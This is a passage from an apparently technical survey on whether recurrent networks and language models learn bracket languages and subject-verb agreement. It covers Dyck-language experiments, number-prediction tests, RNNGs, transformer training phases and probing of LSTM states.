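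They also included a language called Shuffle-2, in which the two types of bracket must balance separately but may cross, as in "([)]". For this task they generated strings with the same Dyck-2 grammar and changed only the correct answers. After "([", the correct answer includes both closing brackets for Shuffle-2 but only one, "]", for Dyck-2. The networks for Dyck-2 and Shuffle-2 had four hidden units, and those for Dyck-1 had three. The table gives the median percentage of correct strings over ten runs.

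| Language | Network | Training strings | New, 2–50 symbols | New, 52–100 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | Simple | 46.96 | 41.89 | 7.19 |
| Dyck-1 | GRU | 100 | 100 | 84.38 |
| Dyck-1 | LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | Simple | 58.16 | 55.37 | 2.75 |
| Shuffle-2 | GRU | 99.97 | 99.93 | 93.12 |
| Shuffle-2 | LSTM | 100 | 100 | 99.35 |
| Dyck-2 | Simple | 14.74 | 12.21 | 0.01 |
| Dyck-2 | GRU | 28.71 | 25.08 | 0.05 |
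| Dyck-2 | LSTM | 35.82 | 31.29 | 0.20 |

On Dyck-1, the worst of the ten LSTMs got 99.98% of the long strings right, and in a further experiment an LSTM with a single hidden unit learned the language. On Dyck-2, the best LSTM got 48.24% of the short strings and 1.46% of the long ones right. The networks failed when they had to remember the order of the open brackets. Neither the strings nor the larger alphabet can explain this failure, because Shuffle-2 used the same kind of string and the same number of units.

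The scoring exaggerates the collapse on long strings, though. A network with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each prediction right would get every prediction right in only about 2 per cent of 76-symbol strings. A network can therefore score near zero even if most of its predictions are correct.

An easier test can hide the failure. Suzgun and colleagues also trained an LSTM to predict only the last bracket of a Dyck-2 string, and it was always right. Two counters are enough for this task, because when only the last bracket is missing, exactly one counter is still at 1. The pattern of the LSTM's cell states suggested that it was counting in some way.

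Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, corrected part of this result. They tuned the training settings more thoroughly, and their LSTMs got 99.5 per cent of Dyck-2 strings right at the training lengths. They report that this held even within the limits of the earlier setup, so the earlier failure on short strings was evidently a failure of training. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, accuracy fell to 75.1 per cent. Both figures are averages over the five best settings, so a typical LSTM would do worse.

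Another remedy is to give the network an actual stack. In *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019), Suzgun's group reported that recurrent networks with external memory could learn languages with several types of bracket. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that such networks are hard to train and have done poorly on practical language tasks.

### A stack of limited depth

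The counting argument against Dyck-2 relies on unlimited nesting. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) studied strings of any length in which at most m brackets can be open at once. They call this language Dyck-(k,m), where k is the number of bracket types. The depth limit seems reasonable for human language, where nested clauses rarely go deeper than three levels.

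They showed how an LSTM can hold the stack by dividing its units into m slots, with the bottom of the stack in slot 1. For "([])" and m = 2, the contents are:

| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Visible in the hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | ( | empty | ( |
| [ | ( | [ | [ |
| ] | ( | empty | ( |
| ) | empty | empty | nothing |

The gates control the stack. At an opening bracket, the candidate values encode the new bracket for every slot, but the input gate is open only at the first free one, and the forget gates preserve everything else. At a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the top slot. The output gate lets only the top slot through to the hidden state. The output layer uses this to determine which closing bracket is allowed, and the gates use it at the next step to locate the top of the stack. A probe on the hidden state would find only the top bracket, although the cell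 state contains all the open brackets.

Each slot has to represent one of k types. A binary code needs ⌈log₂ k⌉ units, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, but the output layer can only compute weighted sums, and it could confuse a code such as 01 with 11, which has a 1 in the same place. Hewitt and colleagues therefore add a reversed copy of the code and some constant units. Their LSTM needs

3m⌈log₂ k⌉ − m

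hidden units in total. For k = 100,000 bracket types, roughly the size of a vocabulary, and m = 3, this comes to 150 units. A network that used one unit for every possible stack would need about 10²⁰.

No other design can use many fewer units. There are k^m possible full stacks, and d units with p bits each have only 2^(dp) possible states, so d must be at least m·log₂ k/p. Unlike Weiss and colleagues, Hewitt's group kept each unit's precision fixed regardless of string length. With fixed precision, even a Dyck-1 counter has a maximum, so the task is possible only if depth is limited.

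This construction shows what an LSTM can represent, but training might not find it. In a short experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTM language models with the number of units given by their formula, for 2 to 128 bracket types and depths of 3 and 5. After 20 million symbols of training, the models' error in predicting closing brackets was below 0.0001 on strings up to twice as long as any in training. With more bracket types and greater depth, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the models can't have memorized each one separately. But they may have used a mechanism other than the slots. The models also trained on far more data than Suzgun's networks, whose 10,000 strings contained at most 500,000 symbols.

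Bhattamishra and colleagues found the same benefit from limiting depth. With depth capped at 10 in both training and testing, their Dyck-2 LSTMs got 99.6 per cent of strings right at lengths of 52 to 100 symbols, and 96.0 per cent at lengths of 102 to 150. So the LSTMs struggle mainly with greater depth rather than greater length.

They also used a probe to read the current depth from the cell state of a trained LSTM, with perfect accuracy. Other probes read each bracket on the stack from the hidden state, but the researchers had trained these together with the LSTM, so it learned to make the brackets easy to extract. This shows that an LSTM can store the stack in a readable form, but an LSTM trained only on prediction may not do so.

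### Why trained counters drift

Even for Dyck-1, where one unit is enough, training doesn't seem to find the exact solution. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, trained ten single-unit LSTMs in the same way as Suzgun's group did. Each got at least 99.8 per cent of strings of 52 to 100 symbols right. On 100 strings of 1,000 symbols, none got any string completely right, and their first mistake came after 917 symbols on average.

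A slight leak in the forget gate could cause this. If f stays just below 1 while the steps are exactly +1 and −1, the unit holds (1 − fⁿ)/(1 − f) after n opening brackets, instead of n. After n closing brackets as well, it should be at zero but holds

−(1 − fⁿ)²/(1 − f) ≈ −n²(1 − f)

where the approximation holds while the total leak is small. With f = 0.9999, the error is only −0.06 for n = 25, the deepest nesting possible in a training string of 50 symbols. The network still predicts correctly, so training has little reason to push the gate any closer to 1. For n = 500 the error is about −24, and the count reaches zero after some 476 closing brackets.

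El-Naggar and colleagues saw errors of this kind. On a string of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of their LSTMs failed shortly before the end, as if the count had reached zero too early. The LSTMs also did better when strings of the same length had shallower nesting. On brief inspection, they found saturated gates in only a few networks. They did not measure the leak separately from the step size, so either or both may be responsible.

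El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, analysed a simpler network exactly. It is a single linear unit that, at each bracket, multiplies its old value by U, then adds a for "(" or b for ")". To count correctly, its value must be zero exactly when the string has as many "(" as ")". For "()" this requires b = −U·a. The string "(())" then gives U·a·(U² − 1), which is zero only if U is 1 or −1, since neither U nor a can be zero. U = −1 fails because it also gives zero for "((". The unit therefore counts correctly only if U = 1 and b = −a, and the researchers prove that these conditions are also sufficient.

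Their trained units came close to these values but generally did not reach them exactly. After training on strings of eight symbols, the units classified all the training strings correctly, but their average accuracy on strings of 50 symbols was between 76.5 and 92.7 per cent, depending on the version of the task. Training on longer strings brought the weights closer to the exact values. This would be expected if training corrects only errors large enough to affect the training strings.

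Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, argue that counting fails because of the training objective. They built a three-unit LSTM by hand that gives the right probabilities for aⁿbⁿ at any n, and compared it with the best of 3,360 trained LSTMs of the same size. The best trained LSTM, whose training data went up to n = 21, was correct up to n = 72, then began to accept strings with one "b" too few.

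The average loss on the training data was 0.358 for both networks, which is expected because long strings are rare. The grammar that generated the strings adds another pair of letters with probability 0.7 and stops with probability 0.3, so a string with n = 73 has a probability of 0.7⁷³ × 0.3, or about one in 680 billion. The loss on a sample of a thousand strings therefore doesn't reflect a failure at that length. Another trained network had a slightly lower loss than the exact one because it had fitted chance patterns in the sample.

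The usual methods for preventing such overfitting worked against the exact solution, because they penalize large weights and the hand-built network uses weights of 127 to saturate its gates. Lan and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to describe the weights and the data, the principle that Voita and Titov applied to probes. They write each weight as a fraction, so 127 takes 19 bits and a less regular value such as 0.337 takes 41. On this measure, where lower is better, the hand-built network scored about 3,920 and the trained one about 5,880.

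The comparison covers one simple language, and the researchers looked around each network along only two random directions in a space of about a hundred weights. Other exact networks with smaller weights may exist elsewhere. But the near-identical losses are good evidence that ordinary training does little to favor an exact counter over an approximate one.

Description length is hard to use in training because it jumps as the weights change, and gradient descent needs a smooth measure. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Lan, Geyer and colleagues used an evolutionary search instead of gradient descent and found small networks that they could prove correct for strings of any length, in languages including aⁿbⁿ. The search also determined the design of the units, so these networks are not LSTMs, and the result doesn't show how to train an LSTM to count exactly.

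## Subject-verb agreement as a test of next-word models

Researchers can check every prediction a network makes about a bracket language because the language has a complete written definition. Although English has no such definition, some of its rules are easy to check one at a time. Much of the early work on grammar in neural networks used subject-verb agreement, the rule that a present-tense verb must match its subject in number.

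### Why the nearest noun is not enough

In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. "Cabinet" is closer to the verb, but it is part of "to the cabinet", which describes the keys. Choosing between "is" and "are" therefore depends on how the words group into phrases. A writer can lengthen the subject without changing the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet in the hall by the stairs are".

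A much simpler rule, agreeing with the nearest noun before the verb, also works most of the time. An attractor is a noun between the subject and the verb that differs from the subject in number, so called because speakers sometimes make the verb agree with it by mistake. "Cabinet" is an attractor in the example above. "Floodwaters" is not one in "Alluvial soils carried in the floodwaters add nutrients", because it is plural like the subject, "soils", and the nearest-noun rule gives the right verb. According to *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018), 95 per cent of the subject-verb pairs in a large sample of Wikipedia have no attractor. A model that used only the nearest noun would therefore do well on ordinary text, and only sentences with attractors would reveal that it was using this rule.

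### Comparing two verb forms

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this into a test of neural networks, the number-prediction test. A language model doesn't output "singular" or "plural", so the test compares the probabilities it gives to the two verb forms. It passes on the example sentence if

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

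where the bar means "given that the text so far is".

Suppose a model gives "are" a probability of 0.03 and "is" 0.02, and spreads the other 0.95 over words such as "and", "were" and "in" (these numbers are invented). It passes because it gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A model that made the verb agree with "cabinet" might give "are" 0.01 and "is" 0.04, and would fail. A model's accuracy is the share of sentences on which it passes, and random guessing gives 50 per cent.

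A model passes if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, however small the difference. With a plural subject, for example, a model that gives "are" 0.0201 and "is" 0.0199 passes. Neither form has to be the most likely next word. For sentences from a corpus, Linzen and colleagues compared the two forms of the verb the writer had used, such as "write" and "writes". They considered comparing the total probability of all plural verbs with that of all singular verbs instead, but words that can be either a noun or a verb might distort those totals.

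### A network trained on agreement itself

Linzen and colleagues began with the most favourable conditions by training a network directly on the task. They collected about 1.35 million present-tense verbs from Wikipedia, with the words that came before them. The form of each verb showed the right answer, so nobody had to mark the subjects. They used 9 per cent of these cases for training and kept 90 per cent for testing, because difficult sentences are rare and they needed enough of them.

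The network was an LSTM with 50 units. It read the words before the verb, and a classifier used its final hidden state to choose singular or plural. The network received each word as an arbitrary code, so it couldn't use the plural ending "-s" as a clue. However, for words outside the 10,000 most common, it received a part-of-speech tag that indicates number. About 7 per cent of the subjects were such words.

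The network chose the wrong number in only 0.83 per cent of cases. Similar networks trained on just the nouns before the verb, in their original order, had error rates of 4.2 per cent with common nouns only and 4.5 per cent with pronouns and proper names as well. Their input lacked words such as "to" and "that", which help to show how a sentence is built, so the full network's low overall error rate is weak evidence that it had learned the agreement rule.

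When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network was wrong in 6.5 per cent of cases with singular subjects and 5.4 per cent with plural ones, while the noun-only networks were wrong in 40 to 46 per cent. With four attractors and no other nouns in between, the error rate was 17.6 per cent for the full network and up to 84 per cent for the noun-only networks. Agreeing with the nearest noun would have been wrong in all these attractor cases, and always choosing the singular would be wrong in 32 per cent of cases overall.

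The network relied heavily on small grammatical words. With a single attractor, its error rate was 3.2 per cent without a relative clause and 9.9 per cent with one introduced by a word such as "that". The rate rose to 25 per cent when this word was left out, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". When no nouns came between the subject and the verb, the network did almost as well at 15 words as at short distances. Linzen and colleagues also plotted the activity of single units and found one that tracked the subject's number through short phrases.

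### The 2016 verdict on next-word training

They then trained the same kind of LSTM on three other tasks, each with less direct help or a different kind of help:

| Training task | What the network received | Errors, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The words before the verb, with the right number as the answer | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The same words and the singular form of the coming verb | 0.8% |
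| Grammaticality | A whole sentence, with the verb's number flipped in half of the cases, and a label of "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" | 2.5% |
| Language modelling | Plain text, with the next word as the answer | 6.78% |

Knowing the verb helped slightly, perhaps because its meaning can suggest the subject. In "People from the capital often eat pizza", "people" is the only noun before the verb that names something that can eat. The grammaticality task did not show the network where an error was, but the network still did better than the noun-only networks.

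The language model made eight times as many errors as the network trained on number prediction. It also did worse than the noun-only networks, which had the advantage of being trained directly on the task. On the hardest sentences it was wrong more than half the time. A model with no information about the subject would be right about half the time, so the attractors must have pushed its predictions towards the wrong verb form.

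Linzen and colleagues recognized that this comparison was unfair to the language model, which had to predict any of 10,000 words with the same 50 units that the other networks used to choose between two answers. They therefore tested one of the largest language models then available, an LSTM with two layers of 8,192 units that Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google had trained on about a billion words. On a sample of 500 sentences with one attractor, the large model made errors on 28.5 per cent and the small one on 32.6 per cent. With four attractors, the large model did worse than always choosing the singular would have.

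Linzen and colleagues concluded that an LSTM can learn agreement, but that predicting the next word does not teach it well enough. They recommended adding direct training on grammar for applications that depend on it. The Google model was crucial to this conclusion because it seemed to rule out too few units or too little training text as the reason for the errors.

### Nonce sentences in four languages

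Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, including Linzen, judged language models much more favourably in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (2018). They also addressed a weakness of the earlier test. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a model could choose "bark" over "barks" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't, without identifying the subject by its place in the sentence.

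To remove such clues, they wrote a program that turns real sentences into nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. The title refers to Noam Chomsky's well-known example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". The procedure works as follows:

1. Take a sentence from a treebank, a collection of text with its grammar marked, in which at least three tokens separate two words that must agree.
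2. Replace every noun, verb, adjective, adverb, proper noun and numeral with a random word of the same part of speech and the same grammatical form, so that a plural noun replaces a plural noun.
3. Leave words such as "the", "it" and "for" as they are, along with the punctuation.
4. Repeat this to make nine nonce versions of each original.

For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" becomes "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find". The program that replaces the words doesn't check what kind of object a verb can take, so it can produce phrases like "stays the shuttle". Nonce sentences are therefore odd in grammar as well as meaning, which may cause some of a model's extra errors on them.

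Gulordava and colleagues trained language models in four languages. For each language they used 90 million tokens of Wikipedia text, a ninth of it for validation. Their larger LSTMs had 650 units per layer. They tried 68 combinations of size and training settings per language and reported the average for the five models with the lowest perplexity. The table gives percentage accuracies for English and Italian.

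| Model | English, original | English, nonce | Italian, original | Italian, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More frequent of the two forms | 65.9 | 42.5 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| 5-gram model | 63.4 | 43.4 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| LSTM limited to five tokens | 70.2 | 58.2 | 81.8 | 78.0 |
| LSTM | 81.0 | 74.1 | 92.1 | 85.5 |

In Hebrew, the LSTMs scored 94.7 per cent on the original sentences and 80.8 per cent on the nonce versions. In Russian, they scored 96.1 and 88.8 per cent. In all four languages, the full LSTM did better than the one limited to five tokens, so it must have used more distant words. On nonce sentences, the 5-gram model did little better than choosing the more frequent form, and slightly worse in Italian. One would expect this if the word sequences in nonce sentences rarely occur in real text.

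The English figures need more caution because the original set has only 41 sentences, so each one counts for 2.4 percentage points. Choosing the more frequent form gets 27 right, and the LSTMs averaged about 33. The nonce set is better evidence because it has 369 sentences and the LSTM's lead over the same baseline is almost 32 points, although all 369 use the same 41 sentence frames as the original set.

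The English average also combines two constructions with opposite results. When a clause separated a subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6 per cent on the originals to 68.7 per cent on the nonce versions. When two verbs joined by a word such as "and" shared a subject, as in the nonce example above, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 82.5 per cent. Gulordava and colleagues attribute the low score on the originals to ambiguous sentences such as "if you have any questions or need/needs", where "needs" could be a noun. The random replacements tended to remove this ambiguity. Because the two results partly offset each other, the average fell only from 81.0 to 74.1 per cent. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement itself fell by about 21 points, so the models seem to have relied considerably on familiar words in English.

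In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) repeated the English test with the model that Gulordava's group had released. They got 78.1 per cent on the original sentences and 70.7 per cent on the nonce sentences. They could not explain why their results differed from those of Gulordava's group, but the difference on the originals amounts to about one sentence.

### Comparison with Italian speakers

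A score of 85.5 per cent on nonsense sentences is hard to judge without knowing how well people do. Gulordava and colleagues gave all 119 Italian originals and their 1,071 nonce versions to native speakers recruited online. Each person read a sentence up to the word being tested, then chose whether the singular or plural form of that word was more plausible. The researchers mixed in an equal number of other sentences to make the purpose less obvious, and discarded the answers of anyone who got more than 20 per cent of a set of unambiguous sentences wrong.

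People chose the right form in 94.5 per cent of the original sentences and 88.4 per cent of the nonce sentences. The LSTMs scored 2.4 and 2.9 points lower. Removing the meaning reduced accuracy by almost the same amount for both, 6.1 points for people and 6.6 for the LSTMs. People were also more likely to choose the right form in sentences where the model gave it a much higher probability than the wrong form.

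Some of the "errors" made by both people and the model are reasonable readings of an ambiguous phrase. One nonce item means roughly "orchard of rules truly pedestrian". The intended answer is a singular "pedestrian", agreeing with "orchard", but both people and the model tended to choose the plural, agreeing with "rules". The averages also cover eight constructions, several of which involve adjectives or participles instead of an ordinary verb. On original sentences with two joined verbs, people scored 94.0 per cent and the LSTMs 83.3. On nonce sentences with a clause between subject and verb, both scored about 92 per cent.

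The Italian set had too few sentences with three or more attractors to analyse. The comparison therefore shows that the LSTMs came close to people on moderately difficult sentences, but not whether they would on the hardest ones.

### Perplexity as a guide to agreement

Among the 68 LSTMs in each language, those with lower perplexity tended to do better on agreement. The correlation ranged from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English (−1 would be a perfect relationship). Gulordava and colleagues took this as a sign that learning grammar is a natural part of getting better at predicting words.

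Perplexity predicts agreement accuracy much less reliably across different kinds of network. *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) describes an experiment by Tran and colleagues that compared an LSTM with a language model that used only attention. The attention model had slightly better perplexity but made three times as many errors on difficult agreement sentences. These sentences are too rare to affect perplexity much. Perplexity is therefore useful for choosing among similar LSTMs, but it can't replace a direct test of agreement.

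### What changed between the two verdicts

The 2016 language model was right in about 93 per cent of cases and the 2018 English models in 81 per cent, but these figures are not directly comparable because the second test was much harder. In most of the Wikipedia cases used in 2016, the subject is close to its verb. Gulordava's 2018 sentences always have at least three tokens between the two, and her English subject-verb cases always contain an embedded clause.

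To compare the models, Gulordava and colleagues ran their English LSTM on Linzen's test sentences, leaving out 187 that were also in its training text. It made far fewer errors than the Google model and came close to the network trained directly on grammatical number. They suspected that careful tuning was important, but their model also had more units than Linzen's small one and was trained on far more text. They left finding the cause to later work.

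In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) isolated some of these factors. They used Linzen's test set and his training text of about 3 million tokens. They searched for good training settings, then varied the number of units in a single-layer LSTM language model. The table gives the percentage of errors by number of attractors. Values marked ≈ were read off a chart.

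| Language model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen's, 50 units | 6.8 | 32.6 | ≈50 | ≈65 | ≈70 |
| Kuncoro's, 50 units | 2.4 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 34.7 |
| Kuncoro's, 150 units | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 17.6 |
| Kuncoro's, 350 units | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 9.7 | 13.8 |
| Google's, tested again | 2.8 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 21.8 | 20.0 |

With the same text and the same 50 units, errors on sentences with one attractor fell from 32.6 to 8.0 per cent, most likely because the training settings were better tuned. Increasing the units to 350 then reduced errors to 3.0 per cent. With four attractors, tuning roughly halved the error rate, and the extra units more than halved it again. Kuncoro and colleagues emphasize the number of units in their abstract, but from their figures, tuning seems to have mattered at least as much. These improvements evidently did not require more training text,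 although more text may have helped Gulordava's models.

The largest of these language models also made fewer errors on sentences with four attractors than Linzen's network, which was trained directly on agreement (13.8 per cent against 17.6). This contradicts the claim that predicting words is not enough to learn agreement. But the language model had seven times as many units, so the comparison doesn't show that predicting words is the better way to learn it.

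The second test of the Google model is harder to explain. Linzen and colleagues had found an error rate of 28.5 per cent on sentences with one attractor, and Kuncoro and colleagues found 8.0 per cent with the same published model. Both used samples of 500 sentences, for which the sampling error is only one or two percentage points, so chance can't account for the gap. Kuncoro and colleagues don't explain the change. If the new figure is right, the main evidence in 2016 that a large model would not help was mistaken.

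The Google model, though far larger, still did worse than Kuncoro's LSTMs with 150 or more units. Kuncoro and colleagues suspect this is because it was trained mostly on news, while the test came from Wikipedia. They also trained a language model that read one character at a time, with 1,800 units. Its error rate was 1.2 per cent without attractors but 27.8 per cent with four. A subject ten words back may be fifty or more characters back, so this model had to retain whether the subject was singular or plural through many more steps.

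Part of the 2016 finding has held up, since errors still rise steeply with each added attractor. Kuncoro's best LSTM made about ten times as many errors with four attractors as with none. Results on this test set may also overstate the models' ability, because the subject is the first noun in about 80 per cent of the sentences with several attractors, as Kuncoro and colleagues point out.

### Networks that build phrases

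An ordinary LSTM reads a sentence as a string of words. Kuncoro and colleagues also tested recurrent neural network grammars (RNNGs), which Dyer and colleagues had introduced in 2016. An RNNG generates a sentence and its phrase structure together. At each step it opens a phrase, produces a word or closes a phrase. It keeps the unfinished parts on a stack, like the stack used to match brackets.

The important step is closing a phrase, when the network replaces the vectors for the phrase's parts on the stack with a single vector that combines them. In "The flowers in the vase are blooming", the stack holds three items when the network has to choose between "is" and "are": the open sentence, the finished noun phrase "The flowers in the vase" and the open verb phrase. "Vase" is no longer a separate item next to the verb. If the combined vector mainly reflects "flowers", the network will choose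 correctly, and earlier work by Kuncoro's group had found that these vectors tend to reflect the main word of a phrase.

The RNNGs did better than the LSTMs on sentences with many attractors. Over ten training runs, they averaged 8.9 per cent errors with four attractors, against 14.1 per cent for the LSTMs, and the worst RNNG beat the best LSTM. With two attractors, the RNNGs averaged 5.5 per cent and the LSTMs 5.8 per cent, and the ranges overlapped. In a separate comparison, the RNNG did slightly worse than the LSTM with one attractor or none. Kuncoro and colleagues suggest that this is because the extra steps of opening and closing phrases separate a subject from a verb that would otherwise be next to it.

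The RNNGs, unlike the LSTMs, learned from parse trees that another program had produced. To find out whether the trees alone explained the improvement, the researchers trained an ordinary LSTM on sentences with the same trees written in as brackets and labels. This LSTM had the same information but no step that combined a phrase into one vector. On sentences with several attractors, it did no better than an LSTM trained on plain words. The improvement therefore seems to come from how the RNNG combines phrases.

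The program that made the trees had read the whole sentence, including the verb, so the trees might have revealed the answer. Kuncoro and colleagues repeated the test with trees that the RNNG built from only the words before the verb. Its error rate with four attractors fell from 9.4 to 7.1 per cent, so such a leak is unlikely to explain the earlier result.

They also compared three orders of building a phrase. A top-down RNNG opens a phrase before producing its words, a bottom-up one forms the phrase after all its parts are complete, and a left-corner one opens it after the first part. With four attractors, the error rate was 8.9 per cent for top-down, 9.7 for bottom-up and 9.9 for left-corner. The top-down advantage was statistically significant, but much smaller than the gap between any of the three and the LSTM.

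The RNNG did better than the LSTM on the hardest agreement sentences, even though its perplexity was worse (77.9 against 72.6). This is another case in which someone choosing a model for agreement by perplexity would have chosen the wrong one.

### The same test on transformers

Researchers have also applied the agreement test to transformers such as BERT. In a blog post with the same title as Kuncoro's paper, Jia (2019) reports that BERT's error rate stayed between 3 and 4 per cent as the number of attractors rose from one to four. BERT also reads the words after the verb, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those of a language model that reads only the words before the verb. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022) compares BERT with people on nonsense sentences. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) re-examines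 the claim that language models reproduce the effects of attractors on human readers.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, used the test to follow how transformers learn agreement. They tested copies, saved at many points in training, of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, each trained ten times from different random starts. Their sentences had the form "The athlete near the bikes knows", and they recorded accuracy separately for every combination of singular and plural nouns.

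The models learned to choose between "is" and "are" in three phases. At first they nearly always gave "is" the higher probability, whatever the subject, because it is the more common word. They then began to match the verb to the noun just before it, so accuracy rose sharply for a plural subject followed by a plural noun and dropped for a singular subject followed by a plural noun. In the third phase, accuracy improved for all combinations. For most other verbs, the plural form is more common, and the same phases occurred with singular and plural reversed.

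The average over all combinations hid most of this because it stayed nearly flat at first, while accuracy rose on some combinations and fell on others. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models first learn how common each word is, then which words follow which, and then longer patterns. Karpathy and colleagues had seen a similar order in their character LSTMs. The sequence fits the results on Linzen's test, where a poorly trained language model made the verb agree with the nearest noun and better ones mostly didn't. But Michaelov and Arnett describe their study as exploratory, and it covers only English sentences in which the attractor is in a prepositional phrase.

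## Reading and correcting number information with probes

The agreement test doesn't show where a network stores the subject's number, or at which word that information becomes wrong, so Giulianelli and colleagues used probes to find out. They studied the English LSTM that Gulordava's group had released. Two members of the team, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema, had already used probes to study how a recurrent network does arithmetic.

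### Two strategies for nested arithmetic

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, trained GRUs with 15 units to read expressions such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))" one symbol at a time and output the answer, here −1. They wrote down two strategies that a network might follow:

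- Recursive: work out each bracket separately, and keep unfinished results on a stack until their brackets close.
- Cumulative: keep one running total for the whole expression, and add or subtract each number as soon as it arrives.

The strategies differ in what the network has to store as it reads. After "three", a network using the recursive strategy stores the value of the current bracket, 2 − 3 = −1. With the cumulative strategy, it stores the running total, 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, where the 3 is added because the minus sign outside the brackets reverses the one inside.

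The researchers trained linear probes to predict these intermediate values from the best GRU's hidden state at every step. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative strategy's values and at 0.52 with the recursive strategy's. Another probe predicted whether the network should add or subtract the next number. Its accuracy was 98 to 100 per cent on expressions with up to five numbers and 93 per cent on those with nine.

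The probes for the cumulative strategy did badly on expressions that nest to the right, such as "(1 − (2 − (3 − 4)))". These should be easy, because no number follows a closing bracket and the network never has to recall an earlier sign. The values the probes predicted also changed a little at every symbol, while a true running total changes only when a number arrives. Hupkes and colleagues therefore describe the cumulative strategy as a rough approximation of what the GRU does. They compared only two strategies, and because they did not edit the network's states, they did not test whether the GRU's answer depends on the running total that the probes found.

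### Where the number is readable

The probes in the agreement study had a simpler task, predicting whether the main verb is singular or plural, but the network was much larger, with two layers of 650 units. Giulianelli and colleagues ran it on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences with five words between subject and verb. After each word they recorded the hidden state, the cell state and the three gates in both layers, and they trained a separate probe on each of these ten components. They gave every vector from a sentence the same label, the grammatical number of its main verb.

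They then tested the probes on other sentences, grouped by whether the language model later preferred the right verb form. The table gives the probes' percentage accuracies, averaged over all the words and over sentences with five to seven words between subject and verb. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Layer and outcome | Hidden state | Cell state | Forget gate | Input gate | Output gate |
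|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, right verb | 74 | 76 | 69 | 68 | 69 |
| First layer, wrong verb | 57 | 58 | 55 | 56 | 56 |
| Second layer, right verb | 90 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 87 |
| Second layer, wrong verb | 62 | 65 | 61 | 60 | 60 |

Probes read the number most accurately from the second layer's cell state, with 91 per cent accuracy when the model chose the right verb and 65 per cent when it chose the wrong one. Probes on the gates were almost as accurate, but the gates may not store the number themselves, because the network computes them from the previous hidden state and they can carry traces of whatever that state contains. Hupkes and colleagues had also advised caution with probes on gates, because a gate affects the output only after a multiplication and a nonlinear step.

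Some of the difference between the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong follows from how the researchers divided them. The model's choice of verb depends directly on the second layer's hidden state just before the verb, so if the choice was wrong, that state probably indicated the wrong number. Earlier words are more informative. In sentences with an attractor three words after the subject, the probes' accuracy on the two groups diverged at the attractor, but it did not diverge in sentences without an attractor. Each group contained only 50 to 100 sentences, so the accuracy at a single word could easily be off by five points or more.

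### Testing a probe at other words

The probes were most accurate at or just after the subject and the verb, and less accurate in between. But the model often chose the right verb form, so it must have kept the subject's number through the intervening words. A probe trained on all the words together could miss the number there if the network changed how it stored it as the sentence went on.

To check, Giulianelli and colleagues borrowed a method from neuroscience, the temporal generalization matrix. They trained a separate probe for each time step and tested each probe at every step. Each entry in the matrix is the accuracy of the probe trained at one step on states from another. Suppose a small network stores the number in one unit at the subject, moves it to a second unit at the next word, and leaves it there. The matrix would look like this:

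| Probe trained on | Tested at the subject | One word later | Two words later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| One word later | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Two words later | 50 | 100 | 100 |

A block of high values means the encoding stays the same over those steps. High values only on the diagonal mean the information is present at every step but its encoding keeps changing. Neuroscientists interpret recordings of brain activity in the same way, for example in *Ensemble representations reveal distinct neural coding of visual working memory*.

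The researchers applied this to the second layer's cell state, in sentences with the subject at step 0, an attractor at step 3 and the verb at step 6. When the model chose the right verb, the probes trained at steps 1 to 5 worked about equally well across the intervening words, with only a slight dip at the attractor. The probe from step 4 transferred best, while those trained at the subject and at the verb transferred poorly. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has at least two codes for number, a short-lived one around the subject and a more stable one that lasts through the following words.

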